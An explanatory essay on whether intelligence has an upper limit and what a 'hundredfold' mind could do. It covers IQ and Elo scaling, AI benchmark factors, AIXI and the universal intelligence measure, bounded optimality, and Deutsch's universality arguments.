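# Is there an upper limit on intelligence, and what could a mind 100 times more capable than a human solve?

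## What a limit on intelligence is, and what "100 times" could mean

Definitions of intelligence vary in detail. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives a typical recent one: the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. A chess program has very little generality and a person has a good deal, although a person would also fail in most of the universe, including the deep sea and the middle of the sky. An upper limit on intelligence, or ceiling, is a level of performance that no mind can exceed.

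The question of a limit on intelligence came up early in the study of thinking machines. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) helped establish "superintelligence" as the usual name for what such a process would produce, a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field.

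Almost everyone who models an intelligence explosion expects it to stop somewhere, but it could stop before reaching any limit that applies to all minds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several lower points where it might stall. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, the best possible neural network may waste most of the computing it uses, and the available training data may lack whole areas of knowledge. A stall at any of these points would show a limit on one way of building minds, but we still wouldn't know whether intelligence in general has a limit.

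### Three questions about a limit

In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then headed the Alignment Research Center, whether intelligence has an upper bound. Christiano replied that it depends on what one means by intelligence, and that the question resembles asking for an upper bound on strength. Speaking off the cuff, he then separated two questions that people often confuse: whether a best possible behaviour exists, and whether a best program exists for a fixed amount of computing. A third question is whether more intelligence keeps changing results.

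A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 codes. Someone who tries codes at random and keeps no record needs 10,000 tries on average, while someone who never repeats a code needs about 5,000. Without any clues, every untried code is equally likely to be right, so the second method is the best any mind can do on this task.

Christiano thinks something similar is true in general. If a little box somewhere in the universe takes in observations and puts out actions, some pattern of outputs will serve a given goal best. A best course of action always exists when the choices and the time are both finite, but it may not otherwise. In a contest to name the largest number, for example, every answer loses to a larger one. Christiano supposed that to find the best pattern, the box would have to simulate every universe it might be in, and guessed that the time required would grow doubly exponentially.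 For a problem of size 10, exponential growth of 2ⁿ gives 1,024 steps, while doubly exponential growth of 2 to the power 2ⁿ gives a number of steps with 309 digits. So on Christiano's view this ceiling exists, but no physical mind can reach it.

The case of fixed computing is simpler. If a machine is allowed 10⁴⁰ operations, which was Christiano's example, only finitely many different programs can run within that limit. On any measure, one of them must score highest, or several must tie. For a smaller example, there are exactly 1,048,576 programs 20 bits long, and they could in principle all be ranked. But the argument doesn't show how good the best program is, and a different program may be best on a different measure. With no cap on computing or program length, Christiano's answer to Patel's question was "probably no".

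Neither point settles whether extra intelligence would make a difference. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Ord likewise notes that an optimal reasoner would still need experiments and could still lose a game whose starting position favored its opponent. A much smarter mind would have no advantage over the methodical person on the bicycle lock unless it noticed wear on the dials. That exception shows how much an apparent ceiling can depend on what counts as part of the task. A person can consistently believe that intelligence could go far beyond the human level and that most of the increase would change little.

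Kelly also doubted that there is much room above human intelligence. He reasoned that every physical quantity known to science is finite, so intelligence is presumably finite too, and he asked what evidence shows "that the limit is not us". His presumption is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that humans are at the limit, which could be any distance above us. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *why do people think humans are stupid* argued that slightly less clever hominids built no civilisation for millions of years, so the species that finally did was probably close to the minimum intelligence needed. This makes a human-level ceiling look like an unlikely coincidence, but it doesn't show how far above us the limit is.

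### Why "100 times" has no settled meaning

Enthusiasts and others often talk about minds many times more intelligent than people. In the philosopher David Thorstad's account of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, artificial agents become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than their creators. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the phrase makes sense only if intelligence is a quantity that can be multiplied.

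IQ does not give "100 times more intelligent" a clear meaning. The original intelligence quotient was a ratio. Psychologists divided a child's mental age, as shown by test scores, by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old scored 150. This method doesn't work for adults, because their test scores stop rising with age. Modern tests instead rank a person against a population, with the average set at 100 and every 15 points equal to one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

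On this scale, an IQ of 200 means 6.7 standard deviations above average, not twice the intelligence of someone with an IQ of 100, much as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. A bell curve puts about one person in 76 billion at that level, and 76 billion is roughly nine times the number of people alive. An IQ of 10,000, the naive reading of "100 times human intelligence", would be 660 standard deviations above average, where there is no one to rank against. The average itself may also shift. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist, recalled the Flynn effect, the disputed finding that testers must keep recalibrating IQ tests because people get better at them.

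Measures built for machines have the same problem, though less obviously. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one in favor of the stronger player. Leaving draws aside, a player rated 2,800 is therefore favored 100 to one over a player rated 2,000. The stronger player is 40 percent better in Elo points but 100 times better in odds. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a strength measured in odds, and that whether chess programs have improved steadily or exponentially depends on which of the two is used.

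In Ord's other example, one program answers 99 percent of questions correctly and its successor answers 99.99 percent. The successor gets about one percent more answers right, but it goes 100 times as long between mistakes, 10,000 questions instead of 100. A flawless program would score 100 percent on the first measure and infinity on the second, so the same ceiling looks like endless growth on the second scale. Ord extends the warning to the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, in human working time. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but a more capable system could still exist.

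### One scale or many

A deeper objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity that any scale could measure. Kelly argues that if it were, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and nobody has the evidence to do that. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could manage, but is dim in other respects. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

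Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that anyone who wants one number for general intelligence must sort all possible tasks into types, give each type a weight, and combine the scores. Each step involves choices that no fact about the world settles, so for every formula that gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a quite different score. They expect artificial minds to be "strange" intelligences, superhuman at some things, poor at others, and prone to errors that few people would make. On their account, tests such as IQ work tolerably for humans but lose their meaning for other minds, because the tests rely on abilities that happen to go together in people.

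If AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, a single number per model, called a common factor, will capture most of the differences between them. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 79.4 percent of the variation in the scores of leading AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75 percent, across 156 language models and ten tests. Abilities in these models go together a good deal more than Kelly's picture would suggest.

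AI models' abilities are not consistently unified, though. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) cites an analysis by Krakauer of 39 models on 14 tests, in which a common factor explained as much as 92 percent of the variation up to early 2024, but only about 64 percent after models specialised for reasoning appeared. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that scores on nearly all tests rise together, but skill at writing code has almost no correlation (0.04) with performance on hard general-knowledge questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a single capability score to each model and finds that it predicts results well, but notes that one model can lead at coding and trail at understanding images.

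These percentages describe only how one group of models differ from one another. Developers tend to improve many abilities at once by training larger models on more data, and that alone would make scores rise together. A common factor also has no natural zero. It measures how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average model, as IQ does for people, so "100 times" would be undefined even if a single factor explained all the differences in scores.

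The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, accepts the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity but denies that much follows from it. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, MIRI argues that humans outclass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not one quantity. A similar gap could open between machines and people, it argues, however complicated intelligence turns out to be.

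This reasoning is sound, since one mind can outdo another at every task anyone cares about even if no number measures by how much. How broad a machine's advantage would be remains in dispute. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine with lasting gaps in its abilities is much more likely than one that beats people at virtually everything, and the chimpanzee comparison doesn't rule that out. It is therefore more practical to ask about ceilings for one kind of task at a time, since the lock has a ceiling regardless of how one judges the octopus.

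### Faster, more numerous or better

Even if intelligence itself can't be multiplied by 100, something else about a mind can be. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms that the book says a superior mind might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, though it isn't necessarily faster at other work.

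Speed is the easiest of these to multiply. A person who operated at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. A factor of 100 is also modest compared with the hardware figures in Bostrom's book, where electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, although component speed is not the same as thinking speed. Wilks doubted that speed has much to do with intelligence, since running enough machines in parallel can always increase it. He thought a very large memory was a better candidate, provided it could be searched efficiently. A memory 100 times larger is easy to define, but its value is hard to judge because a mind that retrieves badly gains little from having more to search.

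It is easier to count copies of a mind than to estimate how much they add. Ten people looking for the same fact on the internet find it only a little sooner than one. Research can be divided up better than that, but still imperfectly. Economists who model the growth of ideas often assume that the output of L researchers working at once rises as L to the power λ, where λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort and time spent coordinating. Ord calls this loss the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, 100 copies would do ten times the work of one.

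A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of significant advances and found a much steeper loss, with advances per scientist falling by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. We can't tell from an informal count whether the decline came from poor organisation or from a shortage of easy discoveries. Better organisation would fix the first problem, but the second would also slow down a single brilliant mind.

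Most people mean quality when they call someone brilliant, and this is the reading of "100 times" that is hard to quantify. *Superintelligence 5* observes that there is no obvious way to multiply quality by a factor, partly because a mind can improve in quality in several ways. Measuring quality by the difficulty of the problems a mind can solve would also require a unit, and the most natural unit of difficulty is the amount of work a problem takes.

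### The hundredfold mind

That suggests a definition precise enough to calculate with. A mind 100 times more capable than a human would do in one year what an able human researcher would do in 100, if ageing, boredom and memory loss never slowed the researcher down. It would complete a five-year doctorate in 18 days and the work of a 40-year career in under five months. One mind running at 100 times human speed would meet this definition, but 100 ordinary researchers generally would not, because of the losses that λ represents.

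By the standards of the field this is a small step up. The Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set their bar for superintelligence at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They add that it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. Taking only 10,000 experts, and ignoring what they would lose to coordination, that is 100,000 years of expert work in one year, or 1,000 times the pace of the hundredfold mind. (Their theoretical endpoint, the agent with the highest possible score on a formal measure of intelligence, lies further up again.)

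The definition covers only mental work, so everything else would still happen at its usual speed. A crystal that takes three weeks to grow would still take three weeks. To a mind that does 100 days' worth of thinking in a day, that wait would seem as long as five years and nine months does to a person.

How much more 100 times the work can achieve depends on the problem. Computer scientists describe this dependence by running time, the number of steps an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure) needs as a function of the size n of its input. For example, finding one name by reading down a list of n party guests takes at most n steps, or at most 1,000 for 1,000 guests. A simple check for shared birthdays that compares every pair of guests takes n(n − 1)/2 steps, or 499,500 for the same party. With 100 times as many steps, the name search can handle 100,000 guests, while the birthday check can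 handle just under 10,000.

Someone who stops to think, however, can solve the birthday problem without comparing any guests. There are only 366 possible dates, so among 1,000 guests two must share one. That idea replaces half a million comparisons. The definition of the hundredfold mind leaves out this difference in quality, meaning better ideas for the same effort. It does include the many good ideas an able researcher would have over a century. It leaves open whether there are ideas such a person would never have, however much time they had, which depends on whether minds differ in kind as well as in pace. For anyone who expects much from better ideas, what the hundredfold mind can do is a minimum. Better ideas would not help with the bicycle lock, because a methodical search is already the best possible method and a finer mind would still need about 5,000 tries.

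## The highest possible score in formal definitions of intelligence

Genewein and colleagues place what they call Universal AI at the top of the scale of machine intelligence, and they consider it well understood in theory. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out the theory in 2000, and Legg and Hutter (2007) used it in *Universal Intelligence* to define intelligence mathematically. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and identified a common element, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically. The resulting score lies between 0 and 1 and has a highest possible value, so on this definition there is an upper limit for all minds.

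### From agents to a score

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards because the agent may not understand language, which is also why dog trainers use treats.

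In their example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. Always guessing one head earns 50 cents a round on average, and nobody can do better. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess.

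Ranking agents by total reward can give different results depending on when the totals are compared. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 rounds they are 900 and 936. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards get. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a discount rate for future rewards by admitting only environments in which the total reward, over all time, never exceeds 1. Agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, written V(π, μ), therefore lies between 0 and 1.

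Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally, and simpler ones get more weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

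They measure simplicity with K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of the environment. The program runs on a universal computer chosen in advance, called the reference machine. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K, because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

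Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, and the score is the weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Σ means the sum over all environments. No program may be the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Since V is also at most 1, no agent can score above 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every agent in fact scores below 1, because the sum includes environments that give no reward whatever the agent does.

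### A case with three environments

Suppose a player has a box with two buttons and gets two presses in total. The box is one of three kinds, and the player doesn't know which. Box A gives a reward of 0.5 for each press of the left button, box B gives 0.5 for each press of the right button, and box C never gives a reward. If we assume for illustration that their descriptions are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

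| Strategy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Press at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Always press left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Press left, switch if unpaid | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 |

No strategy beats the last one. Pressing left first is better because box A has the most weight, and if no money comes out, the box can't be A, so switching loses nothing. Someone who knew in advance which box it was would score 0.75. The other 0.125 is lost in finding out which box it is, and more thinking can't recover it, so a mind 100 times more capable than a human would score 0.625, the same as anyone else who follows this strategy.

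AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's theory, considers every computable environment at once. At each step it works out how likely each environment is, given the starting weights and everything that has happened so far. It then goes through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The score Υ is the expected total reward under the same starting weights, so no other agent can score higher.

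That maximum is an average across possible worlds, so an agent with a lower score can still do better in a particular one. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth outperform AIXI here, and that nobody should want to ride in a car that AIXI is driving. Legg and Hutter give the example of a stranger who hands you a $10 note each time you say yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is the intelligent answer, but unknown to you, the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive by saying no.

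### Getting close to AIXI

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K in every case. Even if one could, going through all possible futures would take far too long. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score itself as only asymptotically computable, so any practical test can only estimate it.

Ordinary programs can still come arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table that stores AIXI's choices for the early steps. Rewards far in the future contribute very little to the total, so a program that stores enough steps scores almost as well as AIXI, whatever it does afterwards. But if each step has ten possible observations, a table for just 20 steps needs about 111 billion billion entries. There is also no general procedure for filling them in, so the proof doesn't provide a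 way to obtain such a program.

### The score depends on the reference machine

A more damaging problem is that K depends on the choice of reference machine. In the button example, suppose that box B takes 1 bit to describe on a different universal computer and box A takes 10. B now has a weight of 1/2 and A has a weight of 1/1,024. Always pressing right, which ignores all the evidence, scores 0.5, less than 0.0005 below the new maximum. The strategy that used to be the best now scores only 0.251.

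The usual reply is that changing machines alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. This reply works for pure prediction because the predictor sees the same sequence whatever it guesses, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. It fails for an agent that acts, because what the agent sees depends on what it does.

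Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can perform badly if its reference machine is poorly chosen. They take any program for choosing actions and construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent acts as that program would. Once the agent departs from the program, the environment gives no more reward. With some reference machines, AIXI assigns this environment an enormous weight, so it copies the program unless the expected future reward from doing so is close to zero. Everything it sees while copying is consistent with that environment, so it never learns that it could have departed without losing all future reward. If the program guesses only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

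It follows that any program, even one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score on some reference machine. AIXI built for one machine can score near the bottom on another. Every machine still has a highest score, but which agents come near it depends on the choice of machine, and nobody knows how to justify that choice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to weighting tasks therefore applies even to the most general measure available.

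Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in these proofs are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. The physicist Markus Müller's 2010 attempt ended in a proof that his method could not work. Making the agent explore more helps. One way to do this, mentioned in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), is Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration can do harm in a world with traps, and one of the exploring agents that Leike and Hutter discuss must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A decade after their paper, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that it is still difficult to prove that any agent this general is objectively optimal.

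Other researchers would change the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, keeps Occam's razor and proposes the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message would then be the volume of the smallest physical device that could emit it. This removes the arbitrary choice of reference machine, at least in principle, although physicists don't yet have a complete description of the universe. Özkural also focuses on prediction, where that choice did the least harm. An agent using these weights might still explore too little.

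### Bennett's alternative ceiling

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that the problem is more basic than a bad choice of machine. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it, so he argues that it makes no sense to ask how intelligent a program is by itself. He calls this mistake computational dualism, comparing it to Descartes' belief that the mind is separate from the body. His main example is AIXI, because its performance depends on an interpreter that the theory does not specify.

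Bennett's alternative treats a mind as part of its environment. A physical system can distinguish only certain facts, which he calls its vocabulary. A task is a set of situations together with the responses that count as correct, and a policy is a constraint on how the system responds. Many policies usually fit the examples seen so far, and his rule is to choose the weakest, the one that rules out the least. Suppose every rainy day so far has been a Tuesday. "It is Tuesday and I carry an umbrella" and "I carry an umbrella" both describe the right behaviour on those days, but only the second, weaker policy still works on a rainy Wednesday.

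If all tasks are equally likely, the weakest correct policy is the most likely to generalize to new ones. The most intelligent possible system therefore combines that policy with the vocabulary that leaves the most room for weak policies. This is another upper limit for all minds, but Bennett says nobody can reach it because the ideal vocabulary may be infinite, while anything we build has a finite one. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

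The criticism of pure software is good, but Bennett's alternative also depends on a choice of weights. He defends treating tasks as equally likely by arguing that any other weighting would mean the environment favoured some goals over others. But our world does present some tasks far more often than others, and a mind suited to those could outperform his ideal here, just as Hibbard's specialised agents outperform AIXI. The proof also doesn't quantify how limited machines will be, so a ceiling that finite systems can't reach could still be far above people.

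### Powerful predictors cannot be simple

AIXI takes only a few lines to define, but *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that no short program can predict nearly as well, even with unlimited time and data. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run the first and always output the opposite of its prediction. The predictor is then wrong about every bit of that output, and the second program is only slightly longer than the first. So every predictor fails on some sequence about as simple as itself, and a predictor that can learn every sequence with a K of up to n must have a K of roughly n or more.

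Legg then showed that beyond a certain n, nobody can prove that any particular predictor has this ability. Suppose we choose a set of axioms and set n at one million. A short program could search all possible proofs for one showing that some predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, and then print that predictor. Besides the axioms and the search routine, the program needs only the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor, but no such predictor can be described in much less than a million bits. The search must therefore fail, even though suitable predictors exist. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, such proofs become impossible when n is around 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text.

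A mind 100 times more capable than a human could not escape this limit by computing for longer, because the argument already allows unlimited computing time. But Legg also proved that one small, fixed predictor eventually learns any sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once n is large enough. For the hundredth bit that allows about 10³⁰ steps, so nobody could generate the sequences that demand a complex predictor in practice. The small predictor is slow, since it tries every program up to a length that grows with the data. Legg's theorems rule out a guarantee covering all sequences up to a given complexity, but they allow minds that predict the actual world much better than we do.

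### The best program for a given machine

If we can't build AIXI, we can look for the best agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per action. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an explicit method, called AIXItl. It first checks every string up to a chosen length to see whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its expected reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are at most l bits long. To choose each action, it runs all of these programs for up to t steps and takes the action from the one with the highest reward estimate.

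The method does at least as well as every program that has such a proof, measured by the rewards those programs can justify. It also takes on the order of 2ˡ × t steps per action, far over the limit it sets for its candidates, and the search for proofs beforehand takes even longer. For programs of 1,000 bits, the factor 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. A computer 100 times faster would give this method almost no advantage, because it could handle programs only six or seven bits longer, which is less than one typed character.

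In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995) set a stricter standard, the program that performs best on a particular machine when its computing time counts against it. Such a program must exist because, as in Christiano's argument, only finitely many programs fit on the machine. For chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, the number of candidates has more than 20 million digits. At least one of them would get the best results under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian did not identify which.

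They did find the best program in simpler cases, such as a machine that must sort each letter before the next arrives. Suppose it has three rules for reading an address, with quality scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, that take two, five and seven seconds. If the next letter comes after six seconds, the best program uses only the five-second rule. On a machine 100 times faster, the best rule takes 0.07 seconds, so quality rises to 0.7. More speed then doesn't help without a better rule, so the limit can shift from the amount of computing to the available ideas.

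### How far below the maximum are people?

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked what a highest possible score would mean for minds that keep improving. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, intelligence could not explode, however fast the players became, because perfect strategies would exist and even children could find them. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end would take far too much computation, so players in a world of chess could keep improving for a very long time without reaching it. Hutter thinks the real world may be infinitely richer than chess, and that minds could likewise approach its ceiling, if AIXI marks one, but never reach it.

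Hutter doubts that humans are close to the maximum. If we were, more advanced minds would differ from us mainly in speed and in what information they had, and we could understand their activities by recording them and playing them back slowly. But dogs are more intelligent than worms, and humans more than dogs, in ways that speed doesn't explain, and he sees no good reason why the series should end with us. He admits that he can't rule out that it does, partly because behaviour that seemed irrational often turns out to be sensible once one knows the person's goal.

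Nobody can calculate a human's score on the formal measure, so it can't settle the matter. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments but were unsure about complex ones. Much of the brain is devoted to processing signals from human senses, and they thought it possible that some learning algorithms score about as well as we do across all environments. A low human score would therefore not mean that people do badly on Earth.

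The size of a gap in score may not show how much the gap matters. Hutter suggests that among minds close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score might decide who survives or holds power, as a split second decides a race. He calls the analogy weak, and the importance of a gap does depend on the contest. In noughts and crosses, for example, an ordinary adult who knows the game will draw with AIXI every time.

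## What every computing mind shares: universality and undecidable questions

The reason no computer can run AIXI goes back to 1936, when the English mathematician Alan Turing wanted to know whether a mechanical method could settle every mathematical question. Nobody had yet defined a mechanical method, so Turing had to do that first (Harper, 2026, *Infinities, impossibilities, and the man in the white linen suit*). He imagined a simple device that moves along a paper tape, one square at a time. At each square it reads a symbol, and a fixed list of rules determines what it writes there and which way it moves next. Such a device could work out anything that a clerk could work out by rote.

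Turing's work implies that very different minds can carry out exactly the same computations, and that there are kinds of question that none of them can answer in every case.

### One machine that runs every program

Here is a complete Turing machine with two states, A and B:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
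| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, stop |

The machine starts in state A on a tape with a 0 in every square. It writes a 1, moves right and switches to B, then writes another 1, moves left and switches back to A. After six steps it stops, leaving four 1s in a row.

A machine's rules are only text, so someone can write them on the tape of another machine. Turing designed a single machine that can imitate any other by reading its rules from the tape and carrying them out. This was the first universal computer, though only on paper. A laptop would be universal too if it had unlimited memory and never broke. Computer scientists have designed universal machines with just 15 states and two symbols, or about 30 rules.

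The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, extended this result to physics, as he explained to Joseph Walker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He proved that a universal quantum computer can perform any computation that any physical object can perform. A Turing machine can compute all the same functions, though it may take far longer.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

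If a brain is a physical object, a universal computer can run whatever program the brain runs. Deutsch concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine capable of every kind of human thought, must be possible. He also concludes that no machine could be more than an AGI, because nothing can compute anything that a universal Turing machine can't.

In the podcast episode *David Deutsch*, Patel asked for the reasoning, and Deutsch divided it into hardware and software. Only speed and memory limit which programs a brain can run, he said, and people can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. If a greater mind had a special organ for insight that we lack, Deutsch argued, that organ could only be another computer. An artificial device could do the same job by working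 out which signals to send to the rest of the brain, so a person with the device would gain the missing ability.

The software half concerns explanations. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality are beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Deutsch thinks that saying we lack something no amount of automation could supply amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural. On his view, humans are universal explainers, able to explain anything that anyone can. After ChatGPT appeared, he told Naval in *The Deutsch Files I* that his view was fundamentally unchanged.

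If he is right, any idea would occur to an able person who had enough time. A superintelligence's only advantages over the hundredfold mind would then be more speed and memory.

Patel tested the claim by asking whether Americans who score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey could create the theory of quantum computing. Between 21 and 24 percent of Americans score at that level, and they may be unable to find the expiry date on a driver's license. Deutsch said they could do it if they took on the culture the work requires. He said only brain damage or a brain already at full capacity would be a true hardware limit. He mentioned a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. He also guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron.

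Evidence against this is hard to imagine, because Deutsch can attribute any failure to understand something to missing software or motivation. Patel thought lower ability was the simpler explanation, and pointed out that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, with a correlation of 0.8. Deutsch replied that parents might be responding to some trait that nobody has thought to measure. That's possible but speculative, and the twins are at least some evidence that differences in people's hardware affect their ability.

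### Following the steps without understanding them

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* applies this case to greater minds. If an AI is an ordinary program, a person could carry it out with paper and pencil, and in that sense human intelligence is equal to any other. The essay estimates that the person would probably be a quadrillion times slower than the AI, and at that rate one second of the AI's thought would take 32 million years to work through. A program with a trillion stored numbers, an illustrative figure, would fill 333 million pages at 3,000 numbers per page.

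A person with enough time and paper could carry out the steps of a computation without understanding them. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* recalled already being able, in kindergarten, to learn every operation needed for formal logic. The child could have worked through an argument about semiconductor physics step by step, but wouldn't have known the reason for any step or been able to rebuild one after forgetting it. The same commenter accepted that a gradually augmented brain might come to understand anything, though the augmented person couldn't go back and explain it to their original self.

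Universality guarantees little, as Deutsch's own example shows. He told Walker's audience that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. It can therefore run any program his brain can, given enough time and memory, but it has never explained anything. The chip lacks the program, and Deutsch agrees that the real problem is creating the knowledge to write it. He conjectures, as a tentative assumption, that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing and that humans acquired it in a single jump. The mathematics of computers doesn't support this conjecture. A universal computer can run any program that someone supplies, but a thinker has to find the idea. Two minds with the same repertoire could differ enormously in which ideas they find in a lifetime, which would be a difference in quality.

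Deutsch's argument has practical force for the hundredfold mind because a person could in principle retrace a day of its work in 100 days. But a person would need 2.7 million years to retrace a day of work by a mind a billion times faster than a human.

Foresight Institute also uses the man in the room to argue for a ceiling on what a fixed amount of computing can achieve. If better programs could keep getting more thought out of each operation without limit, a man shuffling cards could eventually run a superintelligence in real time. He obviously can't, so there must be a limit to how efficient a program can be. Like Christiano's argument about finite programs, this one doesn't establish how high the ceiling is.

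### Ideas that a mind might never reach

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called the possibility that Rees had in mind "cognitive closure". A mind is cognitively closed to a property if it can never form the concepts needed to grasp it, as a monkey's mind presumably is to electrons. McGinn thought human minds were closed to whatever feature of the brain explains consciousness.

Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism doesn't apply to McGinn, who held that the missing feature is natural and that a different kind of mind might easily understand it, even if humans can't. Deutsch could still answer that people with the right additions to their brains would understand it. But McGinn's claim was about human minds as they evolved, so the two disagree partly over whether a rebuilt brain still counts as human.

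The physicist David Wolpert asked in 2022 what we can know about things we can't imagine. A single-celled paramecium can't wonder what it is missing, and we may be in the same position without noticing. We can't check by looking for an idea we are unable to think, because finding it would require thinking it. Wolpert pointed out that all our science and mathematics consist of finite strings of symbols, and wondered whether this reflects the world or only the creatures who evolved language. If every physical process is computable, the program of any greater mind is also a finite string, and we could write it down, though we might not understand it.

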